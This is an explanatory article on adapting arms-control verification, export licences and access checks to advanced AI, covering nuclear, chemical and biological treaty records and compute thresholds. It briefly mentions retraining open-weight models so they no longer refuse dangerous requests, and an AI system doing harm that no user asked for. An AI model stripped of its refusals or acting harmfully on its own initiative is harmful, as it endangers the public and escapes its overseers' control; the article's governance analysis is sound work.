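# Arms-Control-Style Safeguards and Access Restrictions for Advanced AI

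## Kinds of control on dangerous technologies

Arms-control-style safeguards for artificial intelligence (AI) apply the methods of weapons treaties to a largely civilian technology. States report what they hold, inspectors check the reports, and an agreed body acts when a state cheats. Access restrictions are a looser group of measures that limit who may buy AI chips, use powerful AI models or talk to chatbots. They resemble export licences, laboratory permits and age limits at bars, and they already apply to AI. The United States requires licences for exports of powerful AI chips, AI companies reserve some capabilities for users they have vetted, and some chatbots check how old their users are.

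Governments control such technologies rather than simply banning them because they are dual-use, meaning they have both harmless and dangerous uses. Chlorine disinfects drinking water and was also a weapon in the Syrian civil war. An AI model that finds software flaws is equally useful to engineers who fix them and thieves who exploit them. A control on a dual-use technology has to allow most activity and stop a small part of it, so someone has to carry out checks. Existing controls differ mainly in what is checked.

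### Materials, transfers, credentials and age

Some controls apply to a material or a machine. A nuclear weapon, for example, needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make but can easily be weighed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives 8 kilograms as roughly the amount of plutonium at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out.

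Much of the vocabulary of AI control comes from arms control. A declaration is a party's own account of the items or activities it must report, which inspectors compare with what they find. Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping to a rule. Safeguards are the technical measures inspectors use to confirm that nobody is using a permitted activity for a forbidden purpose. Diversion means moving a controlled item from its permitted use or owner to a forbidden one. Where an agreement covers all of a state's nuclear material, the IAEA also counts removal from peaceful activities "for purposes unknown" as diversion, so inspectors don't have to show that the material went into a weapon. A state can also cheat without removing any declared material. Operators can put undeclared uranium into a declared reactor and take plutonium out, which the IAEA calls misuse. The AI equivalent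 would be running a forbidden job in a data centre without removing any chips.

Export controls regulate transfers by legally requiring exporters to obtain a licence before sending listed goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, keeps a "trigger list" of reactors, nuclear material and purpose-built equipment, and a second list of dual-use items that could make a major contribution to a bomb. Licensing officers have most of their power before the goods leave. Afterwards the item is under another government's jurisdiction, and finding out where it went depends on that government, the buyer or intelligence services.

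Pathogens are hard to control by weight because a drop of culture can grow into a flask of it within days. States therefore put much of their effort into checking the credentials of people and laboratories. In the United States, a laboratory that wants to hold the anthrax bacterium or the Ebola virus must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, and the FBI screens the staff who will have access. Chemicals get similar treatment in addition to the inspections. VERTIC, a London organisation that advises governments on carrying out treaties, recommends in *National Implementation Measures* that states license any activity involving the chemicals listed in the chemical weapons treaty, and that they have powers to prosecute offenders. A credential check establishes who someone is and what they have done, but whoever runs it can only guess what that person will do.

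An age limit is a credential check in which the seller has to verify only a date of birth, without judging skill, purpose or honesty. But a website with millions of visitors cannot wait weeks for each check, as a laboratory can while the authorities look into one microbiologist. To keep children out, the website also has to make every adult prove their age.

### Seven regimes side by side

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the purpose, powers, governance and known breaches of five international arrangements: the IAEA, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Biological Weapons Convention, the US-Russian treaties on long-range nuclear arms, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which exporting states coordinate their control lists. The comparison below adds two kinds of control that national authorities run.

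| Regime | Object of control | Who checks | Means | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Uranium, plutonium and thorium, and the plants that handle them | IAEA inspectors | Declarations, inspections, seals, cameras, samples | Report to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons, their ingredients and the plants that could make them | OPCW inspectors | Declarations, routine and short-notice inspections, supervised destruction | Loss of treaty rights, collective measures, referral to the UN |
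| Biological Weapons Convention | Germs and toxins held for hostile purposes | No inspectorate; states consult one another | Voluntary exchange of information, review conferences | Complaint to the UN Security Council |
| US-Russian arms treaties (the last expired in 2026) | Missiles, launchers and bombers, with warheads attributed to them | Each side checks the other | Satellites, exchanges of data, on-site inspections | None beyond protest, suspension or withdrawal |
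| Export-control lists | Listed goods, software and technology | National licensing offices and customs | Licence applications, checks on the buyer and the end use | Refusal of a licence, fines, prosecution |
| Licences to hold dangerous pathogens | Laboratories and their staff | National health, farming or security authorities | Registration, background checks, laboratory inspections | Loss of the licence, fines, prosecution |
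| Age limits on alcohol, gambling and pornography | The customer's age | The seller or website, under a regulator | Identity documents, face scans, test purchases | Fines, loss of the licence, in some countries blocking of the website |

Only the nuclear and chemical regimes have a standing international inspectorate. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 sites. The biological treaty has a comparable membership but no inspectorate. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, calls the missing inspection body a fatal gap that AI is now exposing. Wassenaar has no inspectors either. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can veto changes to the control lists, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has used its veto to block updates.

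Sanctions are weaker against more powerful offenders. A bar that serves children can lose its licence within weeks, but the IAEA cannot impose sanctions on a state that breaks its nuclear commitments. It reports the breach to the UN Security Council, where five countries hold a veto. Two of them, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading AI companies, so if an AI agreement copied this arrangement, either country could veto sanctions for its own breach.

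Treaties often count a stand-in for what their parties fear. The US-Russian treaties limited missiles, submarines and bombers, and dealt with warheads only indirectly, through agreed counting rules. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that the purpose was to prevent a surprise first strike, in which a stored warhead could play no part. Proposals to count AI chips similarly assume that the hardware is a good enough proxy for the models it produces.

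### How an AI model is made and reached

Large AI models are trained in data centres, buildings full of networked computers, where tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips work on one job. During a training run, the chips process huge amounts of text, images and other data, and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model. A training run can occupy a whole data centre for months, but the resulting weights fit on a storage device that a person can carry in one hand.

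Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute behind the top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years. It also distinguishes FLOP from FLOPS, which measures speed in operations per second. The limits it mentions in regulatory proposals include 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOPS for a cluster of chips. A cluster running at that speed would reach the training limit in 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours. Real clusters fall well short of their rated speed, but one rated at the limit could still pass the training limit within days. An inspector who visited once a month might find every chip in place but arrive after a prohibited run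 had finished.

A company can give people access to a finished model in two ways. It can keep the weights on servers it owns or rents and let users send requests over the internet, which gives it more control because it can refuse requests, record them and close accounts. Or it can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. The company then cannot recall the files or see what people do with them, and a user with some skill can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Running the model still requires chips, but far fewer than training it did.

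A control could act at several points along this path:

- When a chip is made or sold. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and an export licence or a check on the buyer can stop a sale.
- In the data centre, where inspectors could count chips and look for evidence of what they are running. Owners also rent chips out by the hour, so a renter may need as much checking as a buyer.
- At the training run itself. A law or treaty can set a ceiling in FLOP, or require notice and testing above one.
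- Around the weights, by protecting them from theft and by deciding whether the developer may publish them.
- At the door of the service, where the company can ask who a user is, where they live, what they do for a living or how old they are.

Chips, like plutonium, are scarce, physical and countable. Model weights are more like a pathogen, because one stolen copy can become a thousand within a day. This is a reason to expect nuclear-style controls to work better at the early stages of AI development, such as acquiring chips, than at the later ones. Even for chips the comparison is imperfect, because no threshold is as settled as the 8-kilogram figure for plutonium. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that any fixed compute threshold goes out of date as researchers find ways to get the same capability from less compute.

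### Rule, detection and response

Wherever control is applied, a regime needs a rule that defines what is forbidden, a way to detect breaches, and a response to them. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who are campaigning for a global "pause button" on large training runs, make a similar division and explain it with taxes. The tax code defines what people owe, employers withhold tax from wages before anyone can cheat, and auditors check the accounts afterwards. They use "enforcement" for both the withholding and the later collection of unpaid tax. It is useful to separate the two, because a measure that makes a breach impossible, such as a chip that cannot run above a limit, reduces the need for detection, while a fine can't be imposed until somebody has been caught.

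The Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons, and divides enforcement among several bodies. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes how technical staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) establish the facts and leave the judgement to its political organs, above all the Executive Council of 41 states. The convention is vague on who makes the final decision that a state has broken the ban. Trapp, who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, infers from the voting rules that the Council can do so by a two-thirds majority. The convention's article *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions* sets out escalating responses. If a state ignores the Council's request to put things right, the full conference of members may suspend the state's rights.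 The conference may recommend collective measures for serious damage to the treaty's purpose, and must bring particularly grave cases before the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, Bashar al-Assad's government declared chemical weapons at 26 locations; the OPCW has since said that it has reason to believe there were about 100 more. After repeated gas attacks, the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first such sanction in the organisation's history. The Associated Press (2026), in *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, reported that Syria regained its vote after five years, once a new government had opened undeclared sites where inspectors found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. The rule was clear, detection worked in part, and the members responded. But it is hard to credit the suspension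 with the result, because it had been in force for years when rebels overthrew Assad in 2024, and the sites opened only after that.

Other regimes have failed because one piece was missing. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but ran a secret weapons programme, which defectors revealed. Detection can also stop while the rules stay in force, as it did in Iran, leaving outsiders no means of telling whether a country is meeting its obligations. ABC News (2026), in *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*, reported in June that the IAEA had been unable to inspect the Iranian nuclear sites affected by the war a year earlier. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, called the lack of information a "serious proliferation concern", according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*.

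Anyone who wants to control advanced AI faces these choices in a rough order. They need to know what inspectors can realistically catch before they decide whether to control chips, models or people. Only then can they design checks on chip sales and rentals, data centres, model releases, users who ask for dangerous capabilities, and the ages of all other users. Penalties come last, but they have to be credible from the start. Weapons treaties provide the longest record of what inspectors can catch.

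## How weapons treaties detect cheating

Inspectors cannot watch all nuclear material constantly, so the IAEA decides in advance how large a diversion they should be able to detect, and how quickly. This amount, called a significant quantity, is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235, the fissile isotope), it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, which would have to be enriched further for use in a bomb, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

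These amounts allow for material a bomb-maker would lose in processing, but a bomb could contain less. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA halved its figure to match, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often and member states would have to pay for the extra visits, which is why Moore calls any change politically charged.

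The time limit for detecting a diversion depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium that is already metal, one to three weeks for plutonium compounds, one to three months for plutonium still in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. For sudden diversions, the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary sets timeliness goals of one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched or natural uranium. The one-month goal is longer than the IAEA's conversion estimates for the materials it covers, so a state that had prepared everything else could finish the parts before inspectors were due to detect the diversion.

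### From declaration to balance

Under nuclear safeguards, a state first declares what nuclear material it has and where. It also submits the design of each plant, preferably long before any material arrives. Inspectors study the design for routes by which material could leave, check that the plant was built to match it, and agree on the points where the operator will measure material that enters, leaves or stays in stock.

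Then the inspectors make their own measurements. They weigh containers, scan them for radiation and send samples to the IAEA's laboratories in Austria. They rarely have time to check everything, so they pick items at random. If a store holds *N* items, and a state would have to empty *D* of them to collect a significant quantity, the number to check is roughly

*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*D*))

where *β* is the probability of missing the theft that the inspectors are willing to accept. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. Taking 8 kilograms means emptying four cans. Inspectors who check 44 cans have a 90 per cent chance of opening at least one empty one, and for a 50 per cent chance they need to check only 16. A more careful state would take 80 grams from every can. Any can would then give it away, but only to an instrument that can detect a 4 per cent shortfall.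 Inspectors therefore check many items roughly and a few precisely.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor material between visits. The simplest seal is a wire loop with unique markings, which nobody can open without leaving traces. Electronic seals monitor a fibre-optic loop and log every opening. While a seal stays intact, inspectors don't have to remeasure what is behind it. If a seal is broken, they measure the contents again, because the break proves little and a worker may have caused it by accident. A state might move material from one plant to another just ahead of the inspectors, who would then count it twice. To prevent this, inspectors visit both plants at once or arrive at random with little notice.

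Finally, the operator and the inspectors balance the books, usually once a year. The operator cleans out the equipment, measures everything on site and compares the result with what the records imply. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships 7,900 should have 600 left. If the operator finds 560, the missing 40 kilograms are called "material unaccounted for" (MUF). In a store of complete fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero because inspectors can count the assemblies, and any other figure calls for an investigation. In a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, MUF is almost never zero, because some of the plutonium sticks to the equipment and every measurement is slightly off.

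### Why accounting alone is not enough

Whether 40 missing kilograms should alarm anyone depends on how accurate the measurements are. For reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA's 2001 glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1 per cent of the plutonium handled between two balances. For 8,000 kilograms a year, that is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. This figure is a standard deviation, so even if no plutonium had been diverted, MUF would be more than 80 kilograms above or below zero in about one year out of three. A shortfall of 40 kilograms, or five significant quantities, would be unremarkable.

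Inspectors also have to decide how often they will accept a false alarm. If they accept one in 5 per cent of balances, they should raise the alarm when MUF exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kilograms. A state that took 8 kilograms would raise the probability of an alarm from 5 per cent to about 6. Inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of an alarm only if the state took twice the threshold, about 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. The IAEA's current glossary mentions a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, which makes small diversions even harder to detect.

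The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan would produce eight tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building irresistible terrorist target, experts say* (2014). In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did a similar calculation for Rokkasho and got 246 kilograms, as Lyman (2005) recounts in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* The plant has not yet opened. Its operator now expects to extract the first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the second half of fiscal 2027 and to reach 3.2 tonnes a year in fiscal 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). Even at that rate, a 1 per cent uncertainty would be 32 kilograms, or four significant quantities.

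More frequent balances would help, because the uncertainty grows with the amount handled. In one week, the plant in the example would process about 154 kilograms with an uncertainty of only 1.5 kilograms, so a sudden loss of 8 kilograms would stand out. But a full inventory takes about a week, so a plant that took one every week would have no time to process anything. Operators can instead estimate how much material is inside the running equipment, a method called near-real-time accountancy, though the estimates add errors. A state could also avoid a sudden loss by taking 150 grams a week, or about 8 kilograms a year. Over a year, random measurement errors partly cancel, but the errors of a badly calibrated instrument add up because they are always in the same direction.

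Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of reprocessing, collected cases in which plants lost track of plutonium. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, material unaccounted for (MUF) had grown to about 69 kilograms by 1994. The likely explanation was powder stuck inside the equipment, but measurements of the powder were uncertain by about 15 per cent, so the IAEA couldn't rule out that a significant quantity was missing. The operator refused to cut the equipment open until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and by late 1996 had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kilograms.

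At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium. The plant's accountants noticed before its safety staff, but only eight months after the leak began. Lyman does not allege theft in either case, but Thorp is still worrying because the plant lost track of more than twenty significant quantities even though no one was trying to hide the loss.

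*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that safeguards planners for Rokkasho had always known that measurements could not statistically detect the loss of one significant quantity from a plant of that size. The IAEA therefore added ways to check that the plant was operating as declared. It installed more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 cameras, and planned to check the plutonium in process about every ten days. Radiation detectors in the canals that lead to the fuel ponds show whether a spent fuel assembly is moving in or out. Other instruments track liquids from tank to tank, so inspectors can compare readings from neighbouring tanks. To hide the removal of plutonium, an operator would have to falsify several sets of readings consistently.

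According to Lyman, the IAEA shares much of this equipment with the Japanese authorities and some with the operator, and the laboratory that analyses the samples is also shared. Sharing saved money at first, but making sure that nobody could alter the data proved expensive, and Ehinger and Johnson recommend separate instruments wherever possible. Lyman also quotes members of the team that designed the system, who credited its success to "open and full cooperation" among the IAEA, Japan and the operator. He objects that a state that meant to cheat would not cooperate in this way. Rokkasho is therefore better evidence of what inspectors can monitor in a cooperative country than of what they could detect in a hostile one.

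### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Even perfect accounts cover only the material a state has declared. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. But Iraqi scientists were secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings on the same site. Routine inspections gave access only to agreed points in declared plants. The scientists relied heavily on electromagnetic separation, a 1940s method that few outsiders expected anyone to revive.

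Inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council had given them sweeping powers. Intelligence agencies and a defector helped them find the sites. Besides working at secret sites, Iraq had started a crash programme to make a bomb from highly enriched reactor fuel that was under safeguards, and hoped to finish before other states could react.

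The IAEA could legally request a "special inspection" outside the declared sites if it found a state's information inadequate, but it had to consult the state first, and the request amounted to an accusation. North Korea refused one in 1993. That year the IAEA began a programme to strengthen safeguards, first with measures it already had the authority to take and then with powers that states would have to grant it. The programme led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplement to a state's safeguards agreement.

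A state that accepts the protocol must declare not only its nuclear material but also its uranium mines, research on enrichment even where no uranium is present, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can usually visit such places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already on the site. Mayhew and colleagues add a smaller improvement, multiple-entry visas, which prevent a state from delaying a visit by holding up a visa application. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and send the cloths to a laboratory, where analysts examine single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. If they find one particle of highly enriched uranium from a plant that supposedly makes only reactor fuel, the state has to explain it, even if someone has removed the rest.

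Under the older agreement alone, the IAEA can conclude only that the material a state declared is still in peaceful use. If the protocol is also in force and the evidence supports it, the IAEA can extend that conclusion to all nuclear material in the country. States benefit because the IAEA can then inspect some of their plants less often. Not every state is open to such a check. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that the IAEA's findings covered only the items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only selected facilities in China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

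South Africa was an easier case than Iraq. It had built nuclear weapons in secret, dismantled them, and in the 1990s invited the IAEA to check that nothing remained. According to Mayhew and colleagues, inspectors could go anywhere at any time, and they reconstructed the history of the programme to see whether the declaration was complete. The government had every reason to help them because it had nothing left to hide. When a government is unwilling to help, inspectors need to know where to look. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that they combine their own limited information with voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. The protocol makes it easier to follow up a tip, but it doesn't guarantee that inspectors will receive one. Lyman reports that the IAEA's own head of safeguards conceded that the new powers would not be enough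 to find every secret activity.

### Satellites, inspections and New START

The United States and the Soviet Union at first relied on intelligence alone to detect cheating. They verified their 1972 agreements on missile defences and long-range missile launchers only with "national technical means", the diplomatic term for satellites, earthquake sensors and other equipment that one state uses to observe another from outside. In most of their treaties, they promised not to obstruct this monitoring, for instance by hiding the things they had agreed to limit. Missile silos were well suited to this monitoring because they are large, stay in one place and take a long time to build, but a satellite cannot count the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

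The 1987 treaty that eliminated ground-launched intermediate-range missiles introduced on-site inspections. In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to more extensive inspections in START I, a treaty on long-range weapons. These inspections, set out in a 74-page protocol, included permanent monitoring at the gates of missile factories. According to Mayhew and colleagues, the parties to these treaties tracked each missile from when it was first recorded until it was destroyed or converted. The parties regularly exchanged data on every missile, launcher and bomber, and inspectors checked some of them on site.

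New START, signed in 2010, kept this approach in a simpler form. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose one missile, without the hosts knowing in advance which it would be, and compare its warhead count with the declaration for that missile. The warheads stayed under covers during the count to protect their design. A single false entry might have gone unnoticed, but a state that wanted a militarily useful advantage would have had to falsify many, which would have made detection more likely.

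New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. It had gone without inspections for nearly six of its fifteen years. During that time, the United States could still observe silos and submarines by satellite, but it could not check warhead numbers on site.

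### Chemicals and germs

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the most important chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, along with a few of their immediate ingredients. These have almost no peaceful use, and each state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and dyes that a chemist can turn into mustard gas in one step. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large amounts, such as phosgene, a First World War poison gas that manufacturers now use to make plastics.

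States declare the plants that make or use these chemicals above set amounts, and OPCW inspectors visit some of them to check that the declarations are accurate and that nobody is making weapons there. States must also declare many other chemical plants. The schedules guide inspections, but the ban covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon. Chlorine is on no schedule, because the chemical industry could hardly function if chlorine were restricted like sarin. The Novichok nerve agents were also unscheduled when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. The members added them to Schedule 1 with effect from 2020.

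The convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, including at undeclared sites, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. On paper, these powers exceed those the IAEA has under its standard agreements. Yet no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, even when governments openly accused others of keeping chemical weapons. The accuser might have to reveal its intelligence and could expect a challenge in return, and the accused state would look innocent if inspectors found nothing. The possibility of a challenge may still have deterred some states from cheating, but this can't be judged from the record because the procedure has never been used.

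The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors, and its members have struggled to settle even suspicions that were raised openly. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the site. The dispute lasted until 1992, when Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had been responsible. By then, defectors had revealed the scale of the Soviet weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at supposedly civilian institutes.

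States negotiated for years over a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose drug companies' secrets. The first objection has some force, because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, and workers can sterilise it before inspectors arrive. But a programme as large as the Soviet one needed production plants and testing grounds, and visits would at least have forced the Soviets to hide them better. A small programme in a single laboratory would be much harder to find, with or without a protocol.

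### Three inspections a year or seven

Every regime leaves some chance that a violation will go unnoticed. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on how large that chance could be under a ban on all nuclear tests. Explosions in the air were easy to detect from abroad, but the seismometers of the time could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. So the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

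Suppose sensors recorded 100 suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union each year and inspectors chose among them at random. A single secret test would have a 3 per cent chance of being inspected under the Soviet offer of three inspections a year, and a 7 per cent chance under the American proposal of seven. With five secret tests, the chance of inspecting at least one would rise to 14 per cent and 30 per cent. In practice, intelligence would have led inspectors to the most suspicious tremors, which would have raised the chances under both proposals. Seismologists could not have said whether 14 per cent was too low or 30 per cent enough, because that depended on how much harm a few secret tests could do and how strongly the prospect of being caught would deter Soviet leaders.

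Domestic politics made it harder for the two governments to agree. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev regarded inspections as a cover for spying and believed he had already made a large concession by accepting any. President John F. Kennedy needed the votes of two thirds of the US Senate, where many members thought even seven inspections were too few. The negotiators also had not settled how large an area each inspection would cover or what the inspectors could do there, so a compromise on five inspections might not have saved the agreement.

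The two countries, together with Britain, instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where national technical means were enough to detect violations. Underground tests continued for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban those too. Most of its roughly 300 sensor stations already operate, and they leave far less doubt about whether a test has taken place than the instruments of 1963 did. But the treaty has not entered into force, so its members cannot demand an on-site inspection.

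### When detection worked

Baker compared the records of nuclear verification and found no known major failure in the strongest version of each type: IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the later US-Russian treaties, and the sensors used to detect nuclear tests. They detected all of the few known attempts at a serious violation, but this sample is small and can't include violations that nobody noticed. The evidence on earlier, weaker systems is clearer, because safeguards that concentrated on declared plants repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

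The successes depended a good deal on what the treaties controlled. Uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, and Baker notes that obtaining enough of either in weapon-usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb, so a state cannot easily evade the controls. Missile silos are visible from space, and nuclear explosions cause tremors that can be detected in other countries. The Soviet biological weapons programme produced no comparable signs that outsiders could interpret with confidence, and it took insiders to expose it.

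Inspectors needed access as much as instruments. In South Africa, they could go wherever they needed to resolve a doubt, while in Iraq before 1991 they had no routine right to see secret work even when it was a short walk away. They also needed to know which buildings to inspect, usually from an intelligence agency with satellites or informants. And a government had to keep letting them in, either because it wanted something in return, as South Africa did, or because it had lost a war. Once Russia no longer saw enough benefit in New START inspections, the United States could not restore them.

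Detection was also easier when the forbidden activity was slow. Building a missile silo took long enough that a satellite could pass over the site many times. But a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts between two monthly inspections.

The strongest systems all grew stronger over time. The IAEA's authority expanded from research reactors to all the nuclear plants in a country, and the United States and the Soviet Union tried inspections of intermediate-range missiles before allowing inspections of long-range ones. Late additions can be costly. At Rokkasho, tests before the plant opened found air collecting under metal sleeves in the tank where operators take their first precise measurement of dissolved fuel, which distorted the readings. The IAEA asked for a change, and the operator had to cut the sleeves away.

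## Choosing whether to control chips, models or people

The treaties with the best records limited things that inspectors could weigh, count or photograph from orbit. Governments that want to control AI can act on chips, on model weights, on access to a model that a company hosts, or on the people who use it. A good point of control has five properties:

- Scarcity: few parties make or hold the item, so officials have few places to watch.
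- Countability: an inspector can establish how much of it someone has.
- Resistance to copying: a holder cannot turn one into many.
- Necessity: nobody can cause the harm without it.
- Separability: officials can block dangerous uses and leave harmless ones alone.

Together, plutonium and highly enriched uranium meet all of these criteria except separability. A bomb needs one or the other, but power reactors produce plutonium and some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium. Safeguards exist largely to compensate for this overlap between civilian and weapons use. In AI, chips, models and people meet the criteria less well.

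| | Chips | Weights | Access to a hosted model | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Yes, few companies can make the best ones | Only until someone publishes or steals them | Yes, while no open-weight model is as good | No, more than a billion people use AI |
| Countable | Yes, though millions are in use | No, nobody can prove how many copies exist | Yes, the company can log every request | Accounts are, the people behind them less so |
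| Hard to copy | Yes | No | Partly, since customers can share accounts and train other models on the answers | Partly, since impostors can borrow an identity |
| Necessary for the danger | For training, much less for running a finished model | Yes, unless another model will do | Only while no equal model is available elsewhere | Not if an AI system does harm that no user asked for |
| Separable from harmless use | Poorly | Poorly | Fairly well, because the company can refuse single requests | Partly, since credentials reveal little about intentions |

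Most proposals begin with chips because they are scarce, easy to count and impossible to copy without a factory that costs billions of dollars. Sastry, Heim and colleagues made a similar case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), adding that a government can deny someone access to compute but not to an idea. Ownership is also concentrated. Colin Kahl writes in Foreign Affairs that US companies control roughly 70 per cent of global AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 per cent, so an agreement that bound the companies of those two countries would cover about 80 per cent of it.

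Chips are hard to do without because large training runs require so much computation. Three US states have set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a developer might sustain 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would take about 29 days to reach the threshold, and the building housing them would draw well over 100 megawatts.

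Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, and a single server with eight newer Nvidia chips has enough memory to hold it. A thief could therefore run a private copy on one server, though serving millions of customers would still require a data centre.

It is also hard to tell from chips alone what their owners are doing, because the same hardware can train a chatbot or model the climate. US export rules sort chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power that doesn't depend on the job the chip is running. A government that controls chips still needs a threshold to decide which training runs or models it is worried about.

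### Thresholds in training compute

For the usual design of language model, developers estimate the compute of a training run as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes another four. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer chooses both numbers before the run starts. Compute can therefore trigger legal duties before a dangerous model exists, and no test of a finished model can do that.

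| Law | Threshold | Other tests | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, as an indication | Can generate language, or images or video from text | Copyright policy, public summary of training data | Applied from August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | The European Commission can designate others, and developers can contest | Extra duties on risk | As above |
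| California | 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Published safety framework, reports on new models and incidents | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | 10²⁶ operations | As in California | Similar, with faster incident reports and a disclosure of owners | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | 10²⁶ operations | As in California | Annual audits by an outside party | 1 January 2027 |

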